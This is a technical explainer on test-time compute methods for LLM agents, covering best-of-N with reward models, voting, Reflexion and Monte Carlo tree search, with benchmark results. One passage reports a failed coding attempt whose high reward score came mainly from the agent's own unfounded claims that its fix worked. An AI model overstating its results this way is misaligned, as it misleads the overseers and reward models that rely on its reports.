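Raising the sampling temperature can help even if the average attempt gets worse. For example, an agent might always solve 20% of tasks at a low temperature and never solve the rest. At a higher temperature, it might solve 40% of tasks with probability 0.4 per attempt and never solve the rest. Its average success rate falls from 20% to 16%, but its coverage, the share of tasks it solves at least once in eight attempts, rises from 20% to 39%. Whether the user benefits depends on how well the reward model identifies successful attempts, since picking one at random would now succeed less often than before.

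Researchers have used quite different sampling temperatures. Pan and colleagues sampled the first attempt at temperature 0 and the others at 0.5. Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *R2E-Gym*, sampled one attempt at 0 and 25 at 0.8 or 0.9. Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, used 1.0 for every attempt.

Another way to get variety is to combine attempts from different agents. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab built CodeMonkeys, a software-repair system that solved 57.4% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified when it chose among its own patches. When it chose among patches from several leading systems, it solved 66.2%, more than any of those systems alone.

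The attempts are independent, so they can run at the same time. The user waits only for the slowest attempt and the scoring, but pays for every attempt. Pan and colleagues put the usual cost of a software-repair attempt with a leading model at a dollar or more in 2024. At that price, sixteen attempts at each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified would cost at least $8,000.

Scoring an attempt can take relatively little time. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, trained a reward model with 4 billion parameters that scores a trajectory in about 1.1 seconds. OpenAI's o3, a general-purpose reasoning model, took 17 seconds to produce the same assessments.

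Some systems save money by making attempts less independent of each other. *SWE-Replay* (2026) reuses earlier attempts instead of starting each new one from scratch. It cost up to 17.4% less than plain repeated sampling and solved more tasks. *SWE-TRACE* scores candidate actions during an attempt and drops weak ones before they lead to more tool calls. This reduces the number of full attempts needed, but the scorer must be reliable on unfinished repairs.

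### Choosing among software patches

Much of the evidence for best-of-N with agents comes from software repair, particularly SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark uses hidden tests to grade the patch that the planner returns, so the planner has to choose among its attempts without them. It can use a learned reward model (which software researchers often call a critic or verifier), other tests, or both.

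Pan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, an open-weight coding model, to read a trajectory and answer whether the agent had solved the task. The training set contained 1,318 successes and the same number of failures. The score is the probability of "yes" relative to "no":

$$R(x,h) = \frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{yes}) + P(\text{no})}$$

If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" a probability of 0.2, the score is 0.75. Choosing the highest-scoring attempt raised the success rate from 20.6% to 29.8% with eight attempts and to 32.0% with sixteen. That is about half the improvement an oracle would have achieved.

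This kind of yes/no training did badly in ARMAP. One difference is that Pan and colleagues labelled real attempts by running tests, whereas ARMAP's failures came from an LLM altering good trajectories. A version of Pan and colleagues' reward model trained only on trajectories from GPT and Claude levelled off at around 22%, while one also trained on the agent's own attempts reached about 27% with eight attempts to choose from. The reward model apparently has to learn the particular mistakes of the agent it will judge.

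Running tests gives more direct evidence, but an LLM usually has to write the tests first. Jain and colleagues trained a separate testing agent that explores the repository and writes a script of ten tests. Their planner first runs the project's existing tests and keeps the patches that pass the most of them, to avoid repairs that break something else. It then ranks those patches by how many of the new tests they pass.

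With 26 attempts, this raised the success rate from 34.4% to 43.7%. Using a learned reward model to choose among the same attempts gave 42.8%. Both methods levelled off quickly, although coverage (the share of tasks solved by at least one attempt) was 64.4%.

For most bugs, fewer than 20% of the generated tests distinguished the best-ranked correct patches from the incorrect ones, so patches often tied. Many tests never reproduced the bug, and others were broken and failed even on the correct repair. For a small share of bugs, up to 10% of the tests passed incorrect patches and failed correct ones.

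The learned reward model rarely gives two attempts the same score, but the agent's own account of its work strongly influences those scores. In one failed attempt, the passages that contributed most to the high score were the agent's statements that the fix worked and that it had handled edge cases. When Jain and colleagues trained a version on the patches alone, the result fell from 42.8% to 37.6%. The rest of the trajectory therefore contains useful evidence as well as misleading claims, so removing it isn't a solution.

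Jain and colleagues combined the two methods by keeping only the patches with the highest learned scores, then ranking those by the number of tests passed plus the learned score, which is between 0 and 1. A patch that passes seven tests with a learned score of 0.3 gets 7.3 and ranks above one that passes six with a score of 0.9, which gets 6.9. The learned score therefore only decides between patches that pass the same number of tests. This reached 51.0%, which is 55% of the possible improvement, while either method alone achieved about 30% of it.

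The combination also made extra testing a better use of spending than extra repair attempts. Increasing repair attempts from 16 to 21 raised the result from 47.6% to 48.4%. Keeping 16 attempts and running the testing agent five more times raised it to 49.3%, and those runs usually cost much less than repair attempts.

Learned reward models have since improved. In *SOTA on SWE-Bench Verified with Inference-Time Scaling and Critic Model*, Wang (2025) reported that choosing among five attempts raised the score of OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, from 60.6% to 66.4%. Shum and colleagues made 32 attempts per task with two Qwen3-Coder models. Choosing among these with their reward model raised the score of the smaller model, Flash, from 51.6% to 62.0%, and that of the larger, Max, from 67.0% to 74.6%.

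Older selectors were of little help in choosing among those attempts. With Max, Pan and colleagues' reward model reached only 65.4%, below the average for a single attempt, and the best test-based method reached 67.6%. Trajectory length may explain part of this, since Pan and colleagues' model can read about 32,000 tokens and only 12.5% of Max's trajectories fit within that limit. Shum and colleagues' own reward model reached 67.4% with a limit of 32,000 tokens and 74.4% with a limit of 256,000.

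Wang and colleagues (2026), from the OpenHands team, trained a reward model on real coding sessions. Only about 4% of the sessions' segments had a label for how much of the agent's code survived into the final version, so they also trained the model to predict 24 LLM-labeled features of each segment, such as insufficient testing or a frustrated reply from the user. They then gave the model eight attempts to score for each SWE-bench Verified task, four by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and four by Claude Opus 4.5.

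On the 148 tasks where some attempts succeeded and others failed, best-of-N selection picked a successful attempt 73.8% of the time, compared with 57.9% for a random choice. Selection makes no difference on the other 352 tasks, where the attempts either all succeeded or all failed, so the gain across the full benchmark is about 4.7 points instead of 15.9.

Some of that gain probably came from favouring one Claude model's attempts over the other's. When all four attempts came from the same model, the reward model beat random choice by only 3.9 points for Sonnet and 2.6 for Opus. The smaller number of attempts doesn't explain the drop, since the advantage was already 14.8 points with four attempts drawn from both models.

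The same experiments show that standard accuracy measures poorly predict how often a reward model selects a successful attempt. One such measure, AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. Two versions of the reward model both had an AUC of 0.62, yet one selected successes 73.8% of the time and the other 45.6%, well below random. This is probably because AUC pools attempts at different tasks, while best-of-N depends on which attempt scores highest within a single task.

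The table gives coverage where the researchers stated it as a number.

| Work | What chooses | N | One attempt (%) | Selected (%) | Coverage (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | Reward model | 8 | 20.6 | 29.8 | 37.8 |
| Pan and colleagues | Reward model | 16 | 20.6 | 32.0 | 42.8 |
| Jain and colleagues | Reward model | 26 | 34.4 | 42.8 | 64.4 |
| Jain and colleagues | Generated and existing tests | 26 | 34.4 | 43.7 | 64.4 |
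| Jain and colleagues | Both | 26 | 34.4 | 51.0 | 64.4 |
| Wang | Reward model | 5 | 60.6 | 66.4 | – |
| Shum and colleagues, Flash | Reward model | 32 | 51.6 | 62.0 | – |
| Shum and colleagues, Max | Reward model | 32 | 67.0 | 74.6 | – |
| Wang and colleagues, 148 mixed tasks | Reward model | 8 | 57.9 | 73.8 | 100 (by construction) |

*SWE-World* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2026) reported a larger gain, from 55.0% to 68.2% with eight attempts, but it isn't comparable with the others because its scorer uses information that nobody has for a new bug. The scorer is an LLM that predicts the outcome of the benchmark's hidden tests, and its input includes those tests and the correct patch. Two earlier reward models without this information reached 59.4% and 59.6% on the same attempts, which is closer to what a user could expect.

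### Voting and tournaments

A planner can also choose by majority vote, returning the most common answer without using a reward model. This works for tasks with short answers, but two correct patches rarely match line for line. *Disagree to Explore, Agree to Commit* (2026) tests a looser version, which selects the patch most similar on average to the others. The similarity of two patches is the number of line changes they share divided by the number of distinct line changes across both. Two patches that share three of five distinct changes have a similarity of 0.6.

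Weighted voting combines agreement with scores. It adds up the scores of all the attempts that gave the same answer and returns the answer with the largest total:

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i:\, a_i = a} R(x, h_i)$$

Suppose three attempts give the answer 12, with scores of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4, and a fourth gives 15, with a score of 0.9. Best-of-N returns 15, while weighted voting adds up the scores for each answer and returns 12, which totals 1.4. Weighted voting protects against a single wrong attempt with an inflated score, but it does worse than best-of-N when most attempts make the same mistake and the reward model scores a correct attempt highest.

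A weighted vote needs scores with a meaningful zero, which training with the pairwise loss doesn't provide. If the four scores above were all 0.4 lower, the answer 12 would total 0.2 and the answer 15 would win with 0.5.

In a tournament, a judge compares attempts two at a time. This makes sense when the judge is an LLM that reads both attempts together, since it can focus on their differences. A tournament adds nothing when each attempt already has a fixed score, because the highest-scoring attempt would win every match.

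Comparing every pair takes $N(N-1)/2$ judgements, or ten for five attempts. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a procedure that needs fewer judgements. It starts by placing the five attempts in a random ring and comparing neighbours, which takes five judgements. With three attempts per task, the tournament raised Nemotron 3.5 Super's results by 1.1 points on SWE-bench Verified, 2.4 on SWE-bench Pro and 1.9 on SWE-bench Multilingual. These gains are modest for three times the agent work, though the tournament also had only three attempts to choose from.

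### Choosing how many attempts to make

A fixed $N$ spends as much on an easy task as on a hard one. The simplest alternative is to make attempts one at a time and stop when a score passes a threshold. With a perfect checker and a limit of $N$, the expected number of attempts is

$$\frac{1-(1-p)^N}{p}$$

For $p = 0.2$ and a limit of ten, this is about 4.5 attempts, with the same 89% chance of success as making all ten. The user saves money but may wait longer, because the attempts no longer run in parallel.

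Wang and colleagues tried this on their 148 mixed tasks with a threshold of 0.5 and a limit of eight attempts. The planner needed 1.35 attempts on average and beat random selection by 17.7 points, slightly more than when it scored all eight. That figure is hard to interpret because a version of the reward model trained only on benchmark-style data, which did worse than random at best-of-8, still gained 12.9 points with early stopping. That version may have separated good attempts from bad ones reasonably well at the threshold but given its highest scores to bad ones. OpenHands' *Learning to Verify AI-Generated Code* (2026) describes early stopping as an option in the company's command-line tool, where users can set the threshold.

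A planner can also make a few attempts at every task, then use the spread of their scores to decide which tasks would benefit from more attempts. Li, Qian and Mou (2026) developed a method for this in *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*. The best of many scores comes from the upper tail of the distribution, which they found was often close to that of a normal distribution even when the rest was irregular.

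Their method takes the highest scores from the pilot sample and calculates their mean and variance. From these, it works out the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the normal distribution whose tail would look like that. The predicted best score from $N$ attempts is then

$$\hat{V}_N = \mu + \sigma E(N)$$

where $E(N)$ is the expected maximum of $N$ draws from a standard normal distribution, about 1.16 for five draws and 1.54 for ten. Doubling the attempts from five to ten therefore adds about $0.38\sigma$ to the expected best score.

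Suppose scores for attempts at a sneaker purchase have $\mu = 0.8$ and $\sigma = 0.05$, while those for a speaker purchase have $\mu = 0.4$ and $\sigma = 0.3$. Five more attempts would add about 0.02 to the best sneaker score and 0.11 to the best speaker score, because the gain depends on the spread of the scores, not their average. The planner should therefore allocate them to the speaker purchase. Li and colleagues' full version divides a total budget among many tasks to maximise the weighted sum of predicted best scores. Each extra attempt at a task adds less than the one before, so standard optimisation methods can find the split efficiently.

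The prediction error is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of pilot attempts, so for agents, a pilot large enough to estimate a tail may exceed the user's budget. A scorer that gives nearly every attempt 0 or 1 would also not produce a normal tail.

The larger limitation is that the method predicts the reward model's score. Li and colleagues also evaluated it by the scores it achieved, and they tested it on language-model reasoning rather than agent tasks. An agent may fail a task every time while its scores vary widely. The method would then direct more attempts to that task, even though $p$ is zero.

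Li and colleagues also apply the prediction to unfinished answers. Their search generates several partial answers, completes each one a few times, and uses the remaining budget to complete the one with the highest predicted best score. For example, with a budget of 100 completions, completing eight partial answers five times each uses 40 and leaves 60 for the chosen one. In their experiments, this consistently produced higher scores than best-of-N with the same budget.

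## Reflexion: score an attempt, write down what went wrong, try again

In Reflexion, the agent starts each new attempt with notes on the earlier ones, so it can use what it discovered in them. Best-of-N doesn't allow this because its attempts are independent.

### The loop

*Reflexion* (Shinn et al.) divides the procedure among an actor, an evaluator and a self-reflection model. The actor and the self-reflection model can be the same LLM with different prompts.

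1. The agent makes a complete attempt at the task.
2. The evaluator scores it.
3. If the score counts as a success, the loop ends and returns the attempt.
4. Otherwise, the LLM reads the attempt, the score and any earlier notes, and writes a new note.
5. The note goes into memory, the environment resets, and the agent tries again with the memory in its prompt.

Best-of-N draws every trajectory from the same distribution, $\pi(h \mid x)$. Reflexion draws trajectory $k$ from $\pi(h \mid x, m_1, \dots, m_{k-1})$, where $m_1, \dots, m_{k-1}$ are the notes so far. Any improvement over fresh sampling has to come from the notes. In practice, the memory holds only the last one to three notes to keep the prompt short.

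One ALFWorld chore was to examine a mug with a desk lamp. In the first trial, the agent picked up the mug from a desk that also held a lamp, walked to a different desk, and tried without success to use the lamp from there. In its note, the agent wrongly concluded that it should have looked for the lamp before taking the mug, but it also recorded which desk the lamp was on. That location was enough for it to succeed in the second trial, when it went straight to the right desk, again took the mug first, and switched on the lamp.

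### The original results

The 2023 experiments used GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and their feedback came from quite different sources.

ALFWorld signals only that a chore is complete. Shinn and colleagues therefore added a rule that triggered a reflection if the agent kept repeating an action and getting the same response, or took more than 30 actions. Over 12 trials, the agent completed 130 of 134 chores, a rate 22 percentage points higher than that of an agent that restarted after failures without writing notes.

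On HotpotQA, a set of questions that draw on several Wikipedia articles, the environment reported whether each answer matched the correct one. This signal isn't available when a user asks a new question. Reflexion raised the accuracy of a GPT-4 agent that could search Wikipedia from 39% to 51% on 100 questions. Retrying without notes solved none of the questions that the agent had missed the first time, which is surprising because repeated sampling reliably raises coverage elsewhere.

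For programming, the LLM wrote up to six tests itself, so the loop needed no external tests. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 80% to 91% on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, but fell from 80% to 77% on a similar set called MBPP. The quality of the tests explains much of the difference. Among programs that passed the self-written tests, 1.4% were wrong on HumanEval and 16.3% were wrong on MBPP, and the loop returned these programs without trying again.

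An ablation on 50 hard Rust problems measured the effects of tests and written reflection separately. A single GPT-4 attempt solved 60% of the problems. Adding tests without reflection left the result at 60%, while adding reflection without tests lowered it to 52%, because the model couldn't tell when to stop and broke working programs. Adding both raised it to 68%. Each 8-point difference is only four problems, so the ablation is suggestive at best.

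Reflexion did not work on WebShop. The experiment ended after four trials on 100 shopping requests because the agent showed no sign of improvement and its notes were unhelpful. The paper attributes this to the varied search queries that the store requires.

### Replacing the feedback with a learned reward model

A learned reward model lets Reflexion run on tasks that have no answer key or test suite. In ARMAP, the planner uses the score only to decide when to stop. It runs up to ten trials and returns the first that scores above a threshold, which Chen and colleagues set separately for each task and base model. If none does, the planner returns the last trial on WebShop and the Game of 24, and the first on ScienceWorld.

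Neither fallback uses the scores that the planner has already computed. Returning the highest-scoring trial would take no extra computation and would make the method a kind of best-of-N over related attempts. The threshold is also awkward to choose, because setting it well probably requires some attempts with known results, which ARMAP's training method was meant to make unnecessary.

The ScienceWorld fallback limits how much harm a poor reward model can do, since a later trial replaces the first only if it clears the threshold. Yes/no training lowered Llama 70B's score by about ten points with best-of-N, but only from 59.0 to 57.0 with Reflexion. The same rule also limits the benefit. Phi scored 9.6 with Reflexion and 9.5 with one greedy attempt, possibly because few of its later trials cleared the threshold. Chen and colleagues have another explanation, that Reflexion suits only models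 that are good at learning from trial and error.

The two explanations are compatible. A score of 0.6 against a threshold of 1.0 shows that an attempt fell short but not why, so the base model has to work out the reason itself. If the model overlooked a condition while shopping, it may well overlook it again while writing the note. In the original experiments, StarChat-beta, a weaker open-weight model, solved 26% of HumanEval problems with or without notes.

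### One shopping task in three trials

The following example uses invented scores. The task is again to buy waterproof, soft-soled sneakers in black and blue for less than $90. The threshold is 1.0 and the limit is three trials.

| Trial | Purchase | Reward model's score | True reward | Note for the next trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Canvas sneakers, soft soles, right colour, $54 | 0.1 | 0.75 | "I never checked the material. Search for 'waterproof' and read the description." |
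| 2 | Waterproof sneakers, soft soles, no colour selected, $79 | 0.6 | 0.75 | "I clicked Buy before choosing a colour. Select black and blue first." |
| 3 | The same sneakers in black and blue, $79 | 1.3 | 1.00 | None; the loop stops |

Here each note identifies the real mistake, and the third attempt is correct.

Now suppose the reward model fails to detect the missing colour and gives the second purchase a score of 1.2. The loop stops before the third trial, which would have fixed the mistake, and the user gets sneakers in the wrong colour.

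A score that is too low can also mislead the agent. Suppose the agent selects the colour in the second trial and makes the correct purchase, but the product page describes the shoes as "sealed for wet weather" and the reward model gives them only 0.8. The LLM then has to explain a failure that didn't happen. It writes that sneakers are not waterproof enough and that the agent should look for boots. In the third trial the agent buys rubber boots, which score 0.3. ARMAP's WebShop rule returns the last trial, so the user gets the boots. Its ScienceWorld rule would return the canvas pair from the first trial. Only a rule that kept the highest-scoring trial would return the correct purchase.

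### Correction without outside feedback

Both kinds of mistake appear in a formula from Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*. Let $p$ be the share of first attempts that are correct, $r$ the share of wrong attempts that a revision fixes, and $d$ the share of correct attempts that it spoils. The change in accuracy is

$$\Delta = (1-p)\,r - p\,d$$

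so revision helps only if $p < r/(r+d)$. With $r = 0.2$ and $d = 0.1$, a model that starts at 50% gains 5 points, while one that starts at 80% loses 4. The better the first attempts, the more a careless revision costs.

A perfect evaluator stops the loop at every correct attempt, so $d$ is zero and revision can't hurt. An imperfect reward model can still help a lot. Suppose its threshold sends back 80% of the wrong attempts and 10% of the correct ones, and that the attempts sent back are as easy to fix or spoil as the rest. Then $r$ becomes 0.16 and $d$ becomes 0.01, and revision raises accuracy as long as fewer than 94% of first attempts are correct.

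Much of the reported success of self-correction depended on a perfect evaluator. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) repeated earlier experiments with and without the correct answers. They named *Reflexion* among the studies that had relied on those answers. When they used the correct answers to decide when to stop, GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 75.9% to 84.3%. When the model itself determined when to stop, two rounds of correction lowered accuracy to 74.7%. On a multiple-choice test of common sense, accuracy rose from 75.8% to 89.7% with the answers and fell to 41.8% without them. Part of that rise is expected, because learning that a choice is wrong rules out one option.

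Huang and colleagues also found that a weak first prompt can inflate the gains from self-correction. On a task that requires writing text that includes a given set of concepts, self-correction raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1, using seven model calls. But the feedback prompt contained instructions that the first prompt lacked. With a better first prompt, a single call scored 81.8, and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1.

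Newer models are less likely to change a correct answer to a wrong one. Yang and colleagues had two reasoning models critique and revise their own work on 60 mathematics problems. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash went from 46 correct to 48, and one of the two corrected answers had originally been empty. Qwen3-Next went from 31 to 30. On 100 programming problems, one model stayed at 76 and the other dropped from 99 to 98 after a truncated critique led to an empty submission.

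The same study found a large loss on 160 agent tasks in simulated phone and web apps. Flash completed 78 when it worked normally and 55 when it stopped every two steps to review its progress. Reflexion resets the environment after a failure, but here the agent had to continue from its current state, so it couldn't undo the effects of bad advice.

### A note or a fresh attempt?

Beating a single attempt is an easy test for Reflexion, because the same money could buy more independent attempts. For a rough comparison, suppose a fresh attempt succeeds 20% of the time and writing a note on what went wrong costs an eighth as much as an attempt. Ten fresh attempts then cost as much as nine attempts with eight notes between them. With a perfect evaluator, the two methods do equally well if the notes raise the success rate of each later attempt from 20% to about 22%.

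Early evidence that explaining a failure and trying again beats starting afresh was mixed, even on code, where tests supply real feedback. *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) compared two approaches. In one, models ran the full set of tests, explained each failure and rewrote the program. In the other, they wrote the same number of programs from scratch. For GPT-4 on a set of harder problems, ten first drafts with one repair each solved 1.05 times as many problems as fresh sampling, while two first drafts with ten repairs each solved 0.97 times as many. Most of the value came from having varied first drafts, because a draft that is far from a solution is hard to repair.

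Lack of variety also seems to be the main problem in more recent experiments. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) compared independent solutions with chains in which the model saw its earlier work. Independent sampling did better on competition mathematics and coding for the same number of solutions. The gap remained when the coding chains included error messages and when a perfect selector was used.

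Adding up to 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code left Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy unchanged, so longer prompts weren't the cause. But models that could see an earlier solution spent less time reasoning and tended to repeat that solution. On one problem, the fifth, seventh and eighth programs from Gemini 2.5 Pro were identical, although the same test had failed each time. In mathematics, asking the model to answer again worked better than asking it to find problems in its previous response.

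Reflexion may be less prone to this repetition, because the agent usually reads a short note instead of its entire previous attempt. Gu and colleagues found that showing only the latest solution worked slightly better than showing all of them, which is consistent with this. However, the programming version of Reflexion shows the agent its old code, so the agent may still repeat it.

### When the feedback is reliable or specific

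The best recent evidence for retrying with notes comes from *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which gave three strong models five attempts at each of 89 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1. In the sequential version, which is close to Reflexion, the agent read a summary of its previous attempt, written by the same model, before each retry. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

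| Method | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 69.9 | 75.3 | 59.4 | 68.2 |
| No tests: five independent attempts, model picks one | 74.7 | 79.2 | 62.9 | 72.3 |
| No tests: five successive attempts, last one returned | 73.0 | 73.0 | 61.8 | 69.3 |
| With tests: any of five independent attempts passes | 84.8 | 87.1 | 74.1 | 82.0 |
| With tests: any of five successive attempts passes | 90.4 | 93.3 | 77.6 | 87.1 |

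Without tests, independent attempts did better, partly because the model could choose among them while the sequential method had to return its last attempt. With tests, both methods could keep any attempt that passed, so the remaining difference comes from the summaries. Sequential attempts then solved about 5 percentage points more of the tasks and did better with all three models.

As the method is defined, the tests added only a pass or fail to each summary. Apparently a strong model can often work out why an attempt failed when it is given a reliable fail result. This is encouraging for reward-guided Reflexion, which also gives a verdict without a reason. But these were the benchmark's own grading tests, and a learned reward model would sometimes give the wrong verdict.

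Smaller models can also benefit from retrying if they sample many responses. *ReAPO* (2026) tests a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters on competition mathematics, comparing independent answers with pairs in which the model makes a second attempt after being told that its first attempt failed. Independent answers did slightly better with only a few samples, but the pairs matched the coverage of 2,048 independent answers with about 1.7 times fewer responses. Answers in this competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so with that many samples, some of the benefit may come from not repeating a wrong guess.

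More specific feedback helps further. When Olausson and colleagues replaced GPT-4's explanations of its failed programs with explanations by human programmers, the share of repairs that passed rose from 33.3% to 52.6%. GPT-4 wrote the repairs in both cases, so its own diagnoses had limited the repairs. Weaker models also improved with explanations from stronger ones. GPT-3.5 with GPT-4's feedback beat both fresh sampling and GPT-3.5's self-repair at every budget tested.

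*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) used detailed feedback from Lean, which checks proofs by machine. On a pilot set of programs, a fixed model verified 46.2% with direct repair and 69.2% with a fuller system that also split each proof into smaller goals, so the gain can't be attributed to the feedback alone. In separate experiments, Tan trained open-weight models over several rounds of feedback from a program verifier, which raised their pass rate from 9.7% to 31.1%. Unlike Reflexion, this training changes the weights, and the improvement may include better first attempts as well as better corrections.

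*What Drives Recovery in Agentic Text-to-Cypher?* (2026) reports that correcting database queries based on the database's responses beat drawing three independent samples at the same budget. With GPT-4o, correction scored 0.542 for overlap with a reference, sampling scored 0.467, and a single attempt scored 0.527. This comparison overstates the advantage of correction because the planner that chose among the samples took the first one to return any result. The paper notes that a competent selector would need much the same checking machinery as the correction method.

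Memory seems to matter most when the environment is unfamiliar. Wang and colleagues also tested agents on the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, where the player has to discover the rules. With the same budget of 2,000 actions, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.3 without a memory it could update and 59.3 with one. GPT-5.6 Terra improved less, from 21.1 to 25.9. When the agents could also write their own tools and reusable skills, the scores rose to 77.5 for Opus and 38.2 for Terra, so the agents benefited from carrying forward more than prose notes.

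Reflexion would therefore benefit more from a reward model that scores each requirement separately, much as SWE-TRACE does to rank software repairs, than from ARMAP's single number. In the shopping example, separate scores for colour, price and waterproofing would show that the canvas was the problem, so the LLM would no longer have to guess.

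## Monte Carlo tree search: score partial attempts and branch from the promising ones

After a failed attempt, Reflexion sends the agent back to the start with a note. If the first mistake was at step seven, the agent has to get the first six steps right again. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) stores all its attempts as paths through one tree, so it can return to the point just before the mistake and try a different action.

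Each node of the tree is a situation the agent has reached, and each branch out of it is an action. In the sneaker task, the root is the empty search page, its children are the results pages for different queries, and their children are product pages. In one of ARMAP's WebShop examples, the first query brought up no suitable product. The tree search went back and tried another query, which led to the right item, while the agents without a tree never went back.

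### One round of the search

Each node has a visit count and a value, which estimates how well attempts that pass through the node turn out. MCTS repeats four steps until the search budget runs out:

1. Selection: starting at the root, the planner follows the most promising branch at each node until it reaches one that it hasn't expanded.
2. Expansion: the base model proposes several actions from that node, and the planner adds a child for each.
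3. Evaluation: the reward model scores the new situation.
4. Backup: the planner uses the score to update the value and visit count of every node on the path back to the root.

The rules of a board game determine the possible moves, but a shopping agent can type any query, so the base model has to propose a shortlist of actions. ARMAP considers at most ten actions at each state and ends a trajectory after ten steps. If the right action isn't on the shortlist, searching those branches for longer won't find it.

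The evaluation step can use a reward model in two ways. A process reward model can score the new node directly from the unfinished trajectory. This takes a single call, but the score is a prediction about steps the agent hasn't taken yet. Alternatively, the agent can continue from the new node to the end of the task, which is called a rollout, and an outcome reward model scores the finished trajectory. Judging a result is easier than predicting one, but a rollout can take nearly as much compute as a full attempt. Its result also depends on everything the agent does after the node, so many rollouts from a good position may still fail.

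ARMAP's reward model learned from finished trajectories, so it would suit scoring rollouts. Chen and colleagues don't specify whether their search also scores unfinished trajectories. One of their examples suggests it does, since the search uses the reward model to compare states while the agent is still choosing a product's size and colour.

When the budget runs out, the planner can return the highest-scoring finished trajectory or use the tree to choose only the next action. *EXACT* (Yu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes the two common choices for the next action as the one with the most visits and the one with the highest value. The agent executes the chosen action, and the planner starts a new search from the resulting page.

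### Choosing which branch to follow

A planner that always followed the highest value could spend its whole budget on the first branch that happened to score well. MCTS therefore adds a bonus for branches with few visits. Putta, Mills and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Q*, have the planner pick the child with the highest

$$V + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{1+n}}$$

where $V$ is the child's value, $n$ is the number of visits to the child, $N$ is the number of visits to its parent, and $c$ is a constant that the experimenter chooses. The bonus shrinks as the child collects visits and slowly grows as its parent does. The 1 in the denominator keeps it finite for a child with no visits.

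Suppose the planner has visited a results page ten times. Product A has a value of 0.7 after six visits, product B has a value of 0.5 after two, and product C has a value of 0.1 after two.

| Product | Value | Visits | Bonus at c = 1 | Total at c = 1 | Total at c = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 6 | 0.57 | 1.27 | 0.81 |
| B | 0.5 | 2 | 0.88 | 1.38 | 0.68 |
| C | 0.1 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.28 |

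At $c = 1$ the planner goes to B, because two visits are weak evidence that B is worse than A. At $c = 0.2$ it returns to A, and the choice switches at about $c = 0.66$. These numbers assume scores between 0 and 1, so an experimenter using another scale has to adjust $c$ to match.

### Averaging scores or keeping the highest

Suppose the planner uses $c = 1$ and expands product B. The base model proposes two actions, selecting the black-and-blue option and opening the reviews, and the reward model scores the results 0.9 and 0.3.

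If the backup takes an average, B's new value combines the two old scores with the two new ones:

$$\frac{2 \times 0.5 + 0.9 + 0.3}{4} = 0.55$$

If the backup keeps the highest score, B's value rises to 0.9. The parent now has 12 visits and B has four, and the planner goes to a different product under each rule.

| Backup rule | New value of B | Total for B | Total for A | Next choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
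| Average | 0.55 | 1.25 | 1.30 | A |
| Maximum | 0.90 | 1.60 | 1.30 | B |

If the score of 0.9 is right, keeping the maximum is better than averaging. The agent can select the black-and-blue option without opening the reviews, so a poor score for opening them is no reason to avoid product B, but averaging would still lower B's value.

If the 0.9 is an error and the page deserves 0.3, averaging limits the damage, because four more scores of 0.3 would bring B down to about 0.43. With the maximum, no later score can lower B's value. If each further visit adds one score and none exceeds 0.9, the planner will choose B ten more times before the bonus for A is large enough for it to return to A, and ten trajectories is ARMAP's whole budget for a WebShop task.

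Averaging doesn't prevent a wrong final choice, though, if the mistaken 0.9 belongs to a finished trajectory and the planner returns the highest-scoring one. The user then gets the wrong product under either rule.

ARMAP keeps the maximum score. With so few trajectories, most averages would include only one or two scores anyway, but keeping the maximum makes the search vulnerable to the reward model's largest overestimates. Wei and colleagues recommend the maximum for tasks with a reliable pass-or-fail check, such as code with tests, and averages for noisier domains such as mathematics. A learned reward model that overlooks conditions in an instruction seems closer to the noisy case. For agents, their guide lists a combination of the two, taking the maximum over averages, with 20 to 50 rollouts and a large exploration constant.

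### LATS and Agent Q: search with the true reward

Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models*, added Reflexion's notes to MCTS. Their system, LATS, samples five actions at a node and executes them, and an LLM scores each result. LATS combines that score with how often the base model proposed the same action, since actions proposed repeatedly tend to be better. It then continues from the highest-valued node to the end of the task and averages the final reward into the values of the nodes along the path. LATS adds the notes on failed attempts to the prompts for later actions and scores.

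On 50 WebShop instructions with GPT-3.5, LATS averaged a score of 75.9, compared with 64.2 for Reflexion and 59.1 for best-of-N with 30 attempts. The share of fully correct purchases rose much less, from 32% with best-of-N to 38% with LATS, or three more purchases out of 50. Most of the improvement in average score therefore came from purchases that were still partly wrong.

The comparison also gives LATS more samples, because both methods had 30 trajectories but LATS tried five actions at each expansion. Zhou and colleagues also tested LATS against plain sampling on HotpotQA, the set of Wikipedia questions. With 50 trajectories and five actions per expansion, LATS answered 63% of 100 questions correctly. Making 250 independent attempts per question reached only 42%, so more sampling alone doesn't seem to explain the gain.

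They also removed one part of LATS at a time on the same questions:

| Version | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Full LATS | 63 |
| Without notes | 58 |
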